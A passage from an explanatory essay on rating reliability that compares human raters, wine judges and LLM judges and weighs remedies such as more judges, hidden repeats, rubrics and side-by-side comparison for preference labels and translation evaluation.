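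The low figures are also poor measures of self-consistency. HelpSteer's 3.6% doesn't mean that its raters would repeat 96% of their judgments. Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low figures as a reason to treat HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as nearly clean, and use these datasets' labels as the correct answers in the flipping experiments.

### Artificial flips and real raters

None of these experiments used a flip rate that matched how often real raters contradict themselves. UltraFeedback's labels came from language models, so flipping them reveals little about how people make mistakes. Before adding flips to UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues also removed pairs whose scores differed by half a point or less, the pairs on which a rater would be most likely to change their choice.

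Raters switching their choices on close pairs should do less harm than the same number of switches spread evenly across all pairs, because choosing the slightly worse of two similar responses matters little. Chittepu and colleagues tried to test this with their labels for which of two preferences is stronger. Randomly flipping these labels lowered the trained models' win rates. When they made flips more likely for closer calls, more noise didn't lower the win rate of the version trained on random pairs, which went from 56% to 59%.

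This is weaker support than it seems. The same version had won 62% in the main experiment without flipped labels, so even the lowest level of noise may have hurt its performance. The highest level also affected much more than close calls. If Chittepu and colleagues measured score gaps on UltraFeedback's scale of 1 to 10, even a label with the largest possible gap had a 36% chance of flipping at that level.

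*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested human raters and trained a reward model on preference labels, but it did not test how the raters' inconsistency affected the model. Researchers could test this by asking each rater to judge every pair five times, on different days. They would then train one language model on the first label for each pair and another on the majority of the five. Any reliable difference in quality between the two models would come from the raters' own inconsistency, because the raters and the pairs would be the same.

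## Is a more consistent rater a better one?

Suppose a rater always prefers the longer of two answers, and the longer one is better 60% of the time. This rater always agrees with themselves but is right only 60% of the time. A second rater reads both answers and picks the better one 80% of the time, with errors that are independent from one occasion to the next. The second rater repeats only 68% of their choices, so they look much worse on a retest even though they are right more often. Having each rater judge the same pair three times and taking the majority choice raises the second rater's accuracy to about 90%, while the first rater's stays at 60%.

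For scores, the earlier limit of √reliability is only one part of the relationship:

correlation with quality = correlation of the rater's long-run average with quality × √reliability

A retest measures only a rater's consistency. If a perfectly reliable rater's long-run averages correlate 0.3 with quality, their individual ratings also correlate 0.3 with quality. A rater with a reliability of 0.5 whose long-run averages correlate 0.9 with quality gives individual ratings that correlate 0.64. Removing the second rater's noise would raise that to 0.9, so consistency is worth having as long as the method of achieving it doesn't lower the correlation between long-run averages and quality.

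### Consistency that adds no accuracy

A rater who remembers an answer can repeat the score they gave it before, which makes the retest look perfect. Averaging two independent scores that each have 20 points of noise reduces the noise to about 14 points, but if the second score is a copy of the first, the noise stays at 20 and the developer has paid for a rating that adds no information.

A scale with fewer points also makes matches more common. If a rater with 3.6 points of noise on a 100-point scale scores answers of every quality in whole points, two scores for the same answer match about 8% of the time. If the rater scores in steps of 20, they match about 80% of the time, but the rater's judgment is no better and the coarser scale hides real differences. A short scale can still be sensible. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that scores from people and language models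 matched best on a scale from 0 to 5.

A third way is to show raters the same suggestion each time. If they move their scores towards it, the scores will become more alike even if the suggestion is wrong.

### Raters who start from an AI's marks

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave raters suggestions of this kind to save time. A program based on GPT-4 marked likely errors in translations from English into German. Professional translators corrected the marks and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. About 30% of the translators repeated the work two months later. The table compares these translators with raters who used the same method, Error Span Annotation, without AI marks. The agreement figures are rank correlations.

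| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Self-agreement on scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Self-agreement on marked errors | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Agreement between raters on scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Marked nonsense words as an error | 56% | 71% |
| Scored the original above the version with nonsense | 86% | 76% |

The high self-agreement on marked errors is partly automatic, because a rater who accepted all the AI's marks both times would agree with themselves perfectly. The scores are better evidence, since the raters chose those themselves. Zouhar and colleagues argue that this rules out blind acceptance of the AI's work as the explanation. But the raters scored each passage just after seeing the marks, so the marks could have influenced the scores.

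Some results suggest that the program's marks improved attention. The researchers had inserted nonsense words and deliberately left them unmarked. The assisted raters caught these words more often, and they made as many corrections at the end of the task as at the start. They accepted 84% of the program's marks just before a passage with unmarked nonsense and 73% after it, so they noticed when the program was wrong. Their scores also matched independent professional grades slightly better, with a correlation of 0.29 instead of 0.24. But copying the program's marks would also produce that improvement if the marks were any good.

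Other results suggest anchoring. The assisted raters were better at marking the nonsense but worse at giving the damaged passage a lower score. They also ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, as did the GPT-4 program that marked the errors. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this as a sign of bias.

Both effects probably contributed, but we can't tell from the study how much each did. A better test would use a different program's marks for the second round. Self-agreement should stay high if the first marks had taught raters to read more carefully, and fall if the raters were following the marks.

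### How much do LLM judges vary between runs?

Language models make a good test case because developers can largely choose how consistent a model is. A model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so repeated runs give almost the same verdict.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) left the models' randomness on and ran three models three times with identical instructions. In one task, SummaC, the models decided whether a summary was faithful to an article. In another, MT-Bench, they chose between two chatbots' conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured self-agreement with alpha.

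| Model | Self-agreement, SummaC | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Consistency also depended on what the models were judging. When they scored summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three models scored fluency erratically.

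Turning off the randomness removed nearly all of the models' inconsistency but did not improve their accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it made the models less accurate, but the drops are no larger than the usual variation between runs, so a safer reading is that it made no difference. Taking a majority vote over three runs did improve accuracy, by 1 to 3 points.

### Repeatable and wrong

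Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models at temperature 0 and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the most repeatable model was Qwen 3 8B, a small relative of the Qwen model above. It had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 but also the strongest position bias, 0.192. Position bias here is how far the first response's share of wins is from 50% when the model judges every pair in both orders.

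That bias figure is hard to square with another of the study's results. Swapping the order changed only 19% of Qwen's verdicts, which would limit the bias to about 0.09 if there were no ties. The calculation may have counted ties as losses for the first response, which would make even an unbiased model look biased. The share of verdicts that change with the order is easier to interpret. Here it is for five of the models on JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers:

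| Model | Test-retest reliability | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | Agreement with correct answers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.98 | 37% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 2% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 2% | 0.88 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.88 | 16% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.87 | 20% | 0.37 |

A retest that keeps the responses in the same order doesn't distinguish Qwen 3 8B from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the 17 models with both figures, the correlation between repeatability on JudgeBench and kappa was only 0.32. Without Qwen 3 8B it rises to 0.60, so among the other models, the more repeatable ones tended to be more accurate. Repeatability is some evidence of quality, but a developer who chose an LLM judge by repeatability alone would have picked one of the worst.

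The models did not behave like the rater who always prefers the longer answer. The correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length between the answers was below 0.011 for all 21 models, but Norman and colleagues measured this with only one set of instructions.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), a smaller study, compared LLM judges directly with people. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two small models running on a local computer scored each answer three times.

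| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

The more repeatable model was less accurate. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations, because two people's scores correlated 0.967 on average, which puts the noise ceiling close to 1. People rarely agree this closely when rating open-ended text. The answers may have been easy to tell apart, since they came from a tiny version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The two LLM judges are also far weaker than current models, so Tiwari's results show that a repeatable judge can be inaccurate, but are little evidence of how often this happens with the best judges.

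### When a reliability figure describes the answers

Some reliability statistics don't require repeat ratings. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined one called KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists, and its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223. The correct verdicts, which Zhu knew from having constructed the answers, had a KR-20 of 0.5231, so a perfect judge would have looked just as unreliable by this measure.

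The figure was low mainly because the answers were fairly similar in quality. This is the same range restriction that lowers correlations for closely matched wines. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.7%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by varying only how much the answers differed.

Repeated mistakes can also raise KR-20. If Haiku's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have been about 0.47. But they clustered within particular answers and questions, and the statistic counted some of that pattern as real differences between answers. Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones revealed that it was too generous, crediting answers with 10.4% of the points they had left out but missing only 0.1% of the points they had made.

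### Minutes for models, months for people

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that LLM judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time, and compares this with human agreement rates of 81% and 66% from two earlier studies. But the human rates measure agreement between different people, so the comparable figure for models is the 76% agreement between different LLM judges.

Human retests are a better comparison for the 86%, but the time between judgments also matters. A model's second run usually comes soon after the first, with the same instructions and no memory of the earlier verdict, so only its built-in randomness can change the result. A person's second rating also depends on memory and changes of mind. The chatbot users who repeated 68% of their choices were retested after three days, so the gap between 68% and 86% reflects how the tests were designed as well as the difference between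 people and models.

For a model, the closest equivalent to a long interval between tests is an update. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Random variation between runs had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and all five version changes in the study shifted scores by at least 19 points. A developer who retests a model on the same afternoon will therefore miss the shifts caused by updates, which can be larger than the variation between runs.

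Rewording the instructions is also a fair test, since a developer could have written them differently. In Sunkavalli's study, the models kept nearly the same order from harshest to most lenient when the wording of the Portuguese instructions changed, but not when the wording of the English ones did.

### Should steady models replace noisy people?

Suppose a developer is considering replacing human raters with a model. Each person's score has 20 points of random noise and no bias. The model's score has 2 points of noise, plus an error of about 8 points that depends on the content of the answer and repeats on every run. The average squared error is 400 for one person and 8² + 2² = 68 for one run of the model. Averaging the scores of six people reduces their error to 67, slightly below the model's, while averaging a hundred runs of the model only reduces its error to 64. So the model is the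 better choice when the developer can afford only a few human ratings per answer, unless its bias is large. People can share biases too, and then a larger panel helps less.

Some studies find that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies with models doing the labelling. In the seven studies where people agreed most, their average alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61, and all but one of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, people's average alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an LLM judge looking for undesirable behaviour in AI responses agreed with people 87% of the time. Its kappa with them was 0.71, within 0.05 of people's kappa with each other.

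Matching human agreement is a fairly low standard, however, as it was for GDPval's automated grader. A consistent model can meet it and still make mistakes that a careful panel would not.

The evidence against replacement is strongest where those mistakes affect individual decisions. Sunkavalli also used English essays that two trained people had each scored. The two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Repeating the runs made each model's score steadier but hardly more accurate. The best model came closer to the human scores than a second trained person did on only one of four essay sets.

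Ratings from LLM judges are safer to use as averages than one at a time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared LLM judges' ratings of AI models' behavior with people's ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness on single responses, and were substantially higher for each model's average.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found that three LLM judges agreed with each other about the quality of legal reasoning far more than three law students did (alpha of 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the students). But the models' scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average, and Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable but not valid. The students' scores were too noisy to support so firm a conclusion.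 If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.48. The best model, at 0.33, reached more than two-thirds of that ceiling. The students' alpha was low largely because they gave nearly everything a high score, and their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time.

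Consistent models may also remove disagreements that matter. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the grading rules were clear, the examiners and a panel of three leading models were equally consistent. But the rules did not cover answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores close to those of the two more lenient examiners, and none consistently took the stricter view.

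A developer who chose an LLM judge for its agreement with this panel would get one that grades as the majority did, and its consistency would hide the gap in the rules. But only one examiner took the stricter view, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues can't tell how common that view is. If that examiner graded the same answers again without realizing it and gave them 7, the disagreement would look more like occasion noise than a different reading of the law.

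## What makes ratings more reliable?

Suppose a competition can run twelve tastings of each wine. It could have twelve judges taste the wine once each, one judge taste it twelve times, or something in between. Adding judges and adding repeat tastings reduce different parts of the noise in the ratings.

### More judges or more repeats?

If n judges each score an item m times, and their errors are independent, then

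variance of the average = (severity variance + taste variance) / n + occasion noise variance / (n × m)

Extra tastings by the same judges or new ones reduce occasion noise, because it changes each time. But only adding judges will average out differences in severity and taste, since these stay the same each time a judge tastes.

Take the State Fair's occasion noise of 3.6 points, and suppose that severity has a standard deviation of 2 points and taste of 3. The variances are about 13, 4 and 9. Twelve tastings then give these results:

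| Judges | Tastings each | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 3 | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 12 | 3.8 points |

Even if six judges could taste the wine an unlimited number of times, their average would be only as accurate as the average of twelve judges tasting it once.

Having each judge taste the same wine more than once makes more sense when new judges are expensive. With these variances, two tastings per judge would be best if the cost of recruiting and training a judge, divided by the number of wines they score, equaled the cost of four tastings. When a judge scores a hundred wines, that cost per wine is small, so it is usually better to spend the money on new judges.

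A few repeats are still necessary, because the organiser can't tell from twelve single scores how much of their spread is occasion noise. That matters because a slower pace or a quieter room might reduce occasion noise but won't change anyone's taste. Repeating 200 of 5,000 preference labels adds only 4% to the work. If raters agree with themselves about 70% of the time, those repeats would estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points.

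Gawel and Godden found that combined scores from three tasters were more consistent than individual scores for red wines, though less clearly so for whites. Averaging should help with both, so the tasters may have made some of the same errors on the whites, or the result for whites may be imprecise.

### Choosing consistent judges

Judges can perform poorly in different ways. *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics* (Cao and Stokes, 2010) assessed the judges at a US competition on bias (how severely they score), discrimination (how well they separate better wines from worse ones) and variation (the random noise in their scores).

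Suppose three wines deserve scores of 80, 85 and 90. A biased judge might give them 76, 81 and 86, which the organiser can correct by adding 4 points to each. A judge with high variation might give 83, 81 and 92, and averaging repeated scores for each wine would reduce the variation. A judge with poor discrimination might give 84, 85 and 86. Spreading those scores out would also magnify the noise in them, yet this judge would do very well on a test that only checked whether repeated scores agreed.

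The Australian Wine Research Institute therefore reports both discrimination and consistency to its course participants. It wants the average gap between a taster's repeat scores to be below 4 points. If errors follow a bell curve, a 4-point average gap corresponds to occasion noise of about 3.5 points. The State Fair's judges had almost exactly that much, although the scales may not be comparable.

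*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (Hodgson and Cao, 2014) proposes a formal test for judges. A judge passes by giving identical wines similar awards, and the organiser decides how many neighbouring awards count as similar. For each choice, the paper calculates how likely a judge would be to pass by chance.

The definition of "similar" greatly affects how easy the test is to pass. A judge who chose between no award, bronze, silver and gold at random, with equal probability, would pass a test of four triplicates only about 1% of the time if "similar" meant within two neighbouring awards, but 27% of the time if it meant within three. Real judges don't use all the awards equally, and one who gives almost no awards would pass much more easily.

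Few judges at a major competition passed the test, and many who failed had long experience in the wine trade. This led Hodgson and Cao to doubt that experts can judge consistently at competitions. A more practical problem for organisers is that passing one year may not predict passing the next. The year-to-year correlation at the State Fair was close to zero, though it was based on only 26 judges.

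Pucilowski (2019), the chief judge who approved those tests, recalls a slightly different pattern in *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years*. Over eight to ten years of testing, nobody stayed in the most consistent 15%, but judges in the bottom 15% tended to remain there. That nobody stayed at the top is weak evidence against lasting skill, because even a judge with a 50% chance of reaching the top group each year would do so eight years in a row only 0.4% of the time. Since the worst judges tended to stay the worst, removing them could work better than looking for the best, but Pucilowski gives no figures.

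Selecting the most consistent judges would not help much even if their consistency lasted. Suppose judges' true noise levels vary by 20% around 3.6 points and never change. Keeping the half who were most consistent on four triplicates would lower the average noise to about 3.2 points. Hiring about a quarter more judges would reduce the occasion noise in the average rating by the same amount, and would also average out more of the differences in their severity and taste.

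An organiser can use test results in gentler ways, such as giving erratic judges' scores less weight. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine's *Review on sensory analysis of wine* describes a scheme in which accredited laboratories record each taster's performance and use it to decide how often to hold training.

### Paying raters to agree with themselves

Companies that buy preference labels often have an expert check a sample of each rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that this works badly for preferences, because a careful rater may disagree with the expert about which response is better. They propose showing each rater some pairs of responses twice, without telling them, and basing pay on how often the two labels match.

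In their model, a rater pays attention to a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin on the others. Even with full attention, the two labels on a pair differ with probability δ/2. The chance of a match is then

1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

If δ is 0.1, a rater who attends to every pair matches 95% of the time, and one who attends to 80% of pairs matches 86%. With 100 duplicates and a pass mark of 92 matches, the first rater would fail about 6% of the time and the second would pass about 5% of the time.

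Checking a rater against an expert gives a weaker signal. Suppose an expert chooses the better response 75% of the time, and so does a rater who is paying attention. A fully attentive rater would match the expert on 62.5% of pairs, and one who paid attention to only 80% of pairs would match on 60%. Telling those two raters apart as reliably would take nearly 4,000 checks. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater on three of four real datasets. A company that could afford that many could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

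The advantage of duplicates depends on δ being small. A careful rater who reverses 14% of their choices because the responses are close matches 86% of the time, the same as the rater who ignores a fifth of the pairs. Liu and colleagues treat δ as unrelated to how close the responses are, but in the standard models of choice it rises as they get closer. This assumption is therefore least likely to hold for close pairs, where the calculated advantage of duplicates is largest because expert checks are weakest.

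The model also assumes that a rater who ignores a pair the first time ignores it the second time. If attention varied independently between viewings, a match would be informative only when the rater attended both times, so η² would replace η in the formula. A match rate of 86% would then mean that the rater attended to 89% of pairs instead of 80%.

Liu and colleagues also prove how far different bonuses leave the company's payoff below what it could get if it saw the rater's attention directly. When pay rises in a straight line with the match rate, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of duplicates, and no other scheme shrinks it faster. With a single bonus for passing a threshold, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 duplicates to 400 would therefore cut the first shortfall to about a quarter and the second to about 44%. These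 results assume that raters can adjust their effort by any amount. Earlier research found that the threshold bonus is best when raters can choose only between a few fixed levels of effort.

These proofs apply to raters who fit the model, in which careless labels are random. The rater who always picks the longer response doesn't fit it, and would earn the full bonus with almost no effort. A company that pays for consistency would therefore also need some pairs with a known answer, including pairs where the shorter response is clearly better.

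### Comparing instead of scoring

A company can also change what it asks raters to do. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators assess the same translations in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two side by side, and just saying which of two side by side was better. Each translation had the same three raters for all three methods.

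| | One at a time | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between raters (alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked the same way, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked the same way, English to German | 45% | 79% | – |

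The last two rows show how often a rater marked the same words when two translations contained the same mistake. This is close to self-consistency, although no rater assessed an identical translation twice under the same conditions. Much of the gain is unsurprising, because a rater who can see both translations can copy a mark from one to the other. But raters also became more consistent across translations they had not seen together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Seeing translations side by side may have given them clearer standards. They also worked on the same texts in all three tasks, so familiarity could have helped in the later ones.

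Asking raters only to choose the better translation barely raised agreement, but it cost about a third less than having them mark errors one translation at a time. The study may understate the benefit of comparison. To calculate agreement, Song and colleagues converted each rater's error scores into judgments of which of two translations was better. That step already removes most of the effect of a rater's severity, as a direct comparison does. They also deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which makes agreement harder to reach.

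### Rubrics and second looks

Song and colleagues suspect that asking raters to mark errors helped because a rater who only has to choose must weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. A rubric with fixed weights removes some of that work. The judge who scored the same wine 6.0 and then 6.8, after giving fruit more weight the second time, would have given it the same score twice if the form had set the weights.

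However, a rubric can only settle the questions it covers. The Thai bar examiners graded consistently where the rules were clear, but their grades were far apart on points the rules didn't cover. A more detailed rubric can also give raters more judgments to be inconsistent about, such as the severity and category of each error in a translation. If the rubric weights its criteria wrongly, every rater who follows it makes the same mistake.

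Raters can also review existing work. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues gave professional translators error marks to correct, without telling them whether the marks came from their own earlier work, another person or a program. In the table, the first figure is for Chinese to English and the second for English to German.

| What happened to the earlier marks | Own marks | Another person's | A program's |
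|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81%, 83% | 62%, 67% | 48%, 48% |
| Changed | 8%, 6% | 13%, 12% | 23%, 28% |
| Deleted | 11%, 10% | 25%, 21% | 29%, 25% |
| New marks per 100 earlier ones | 30, 41 | 59, 55 | 174, 202 |

A translator who had marked ten errors typically found three or four more on a second look. The translators could see their earlier marks, so the 81% and 83% don't measure self-consistency. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, the professionals started again without seeing their earlier marks and repeated far fewer of them.

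To test whether the corrected marks were better, Riley and colleagues compared groups with no members in common, so copying could not explain any rise in agreement. They measured how often two sets of marks ranked a pair of translations the same way. When both sets had a second pass, agreement rose from about 53% to 57% for Chinese and from 57% to 65% for German.

When only one side had a second pass, the gain in agreement depended on who did it. Agreement rose by about 1 point for Chinese and 3 for German when translators corrected their own marks, and by about 2 and 4 when they corrected someone else's. The differences are small, but they fit the earlier calculation that a second person adds more than a repeat by the same person. The study doesn't show whether correcting someone's marks is better than having the second person start from scratch and combining the results, which would take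 a similar amount of work.

Raters who start from existing error marks may accept ones that are wrong. Riley and colleagues planted false marks, and translators left 13% of them unchanged for Chinese and 25% for German. A few translators accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%. Starting from a program's marks saved 2% to 12% of the time and mostly improved agreement with the human-only second passes, but a rater who accepts false marks would also keep the program's mistakes.

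### Throwing away the close calls

Dropping weak preferences is the quickest way to make a set of preference labels look more consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this after a retest in which people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices but only 59% of their "slightly better" ones. It kept 291 of the 673 choices that favoured one response.

The discarded labels were noisy but still useful. By the earlier rule for random errors, a label's value for detecting a preference is proportional to 2A − 1, where A is self-agreement, which gives 0.48 for a strong choice and 0.17 for a weak one. The 382 discarded labels would then hold about a third of the information in the data. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 75 repeats and assumes that all pairs of the same strength are equally hard. It still suggests giving weak labels less weight rather than discarding them.

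Filtering also changes what the accuracy figure measures. The reward model's 72.8% accuracy applies only to pairs where someone had a strong preference, which leaves out the other 57% of choices. When a developer compares two versions of a good model, most pairs of responses may well be close, and the developer can't use a test set without close pairs to tell which version handles them better.

People also differ in how readily they say "much better", so filtering on that phrase gives more influence to emphatic raters and less to cautious ones. This brings back a problem similar to the differences in severity that comparisons were supposed to remove.

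### Noise, shifts and hidden disagreement

These remedies don't deal well with errors that push all the scores the same way, so the organiser has to change the tasting conditions. Pucilowski recalls that when State Fair judges knew they were tasting Cabernets from Napa Valley, a region famous for them, they expected so much that none of the 30 to 40 wines won gold. The fair stopped telling judges where a wine came from. Pucilowski also tastes the first wines in a flight again at the end, to avoid penalising them. Organisers can also shift the scores themselves. Judges have told Bodington that competition officials asked them to award more golds.

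| Remedy | Random noise | Systematic shifts | Can it hide disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More judges | Reduces it | Averages out those that differ between judges | No |
| Repeats by the same judge | Reduces it | No effect | No |
| Selecting consistent judges | Reduces it slightly, if consistency lasts | No effect | Not if the test uses only hidden repeats |
| Pay for repeating choices | Reduces careless errors | May reward fixed habits | No |
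| Side-by-side comparison | Reduces it somewhat | Removes severity | No |
| Rubric with fixed weights | Reduces it where weights would vary | Can add one if the weights are wrong | Yes, if judges disagree about the weights |
| Second pass over earlier marks | Recovers missed errors | Can pass on earlier mistakes | Yes, if raters defer to the marks |
| Varied order, withheld information | Little effect | Reduces them | No |
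| Dropping weak preferences | Removes the noisiest items | No effect | Yes |
| Discussion before the final score | Uncertain | No effect on shared ones | Yes |

Discussion is the remedy competitions use most. After scoring alone, State Fair judges compared scores and could change them. Pucilowski told judges that never changing a score was far worse than changing it too often, and urged them to go along with the panel when a sound wine wasn't their style. A colleague may well point out a fault the judge missed, which makes the new score better. But a judge who gives way out of politeness makes the panel look more certain than it is.

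Agreement among a panel's judges can be poor evidence that their rating is reliable, as the hidden repeats show. One Chardonnay won a double gold, which normally requires every judge on the panel to give gold. The same judges scored two other glasses from the same bottle in the same flight, and their average scores were silver minus and bronze plus.
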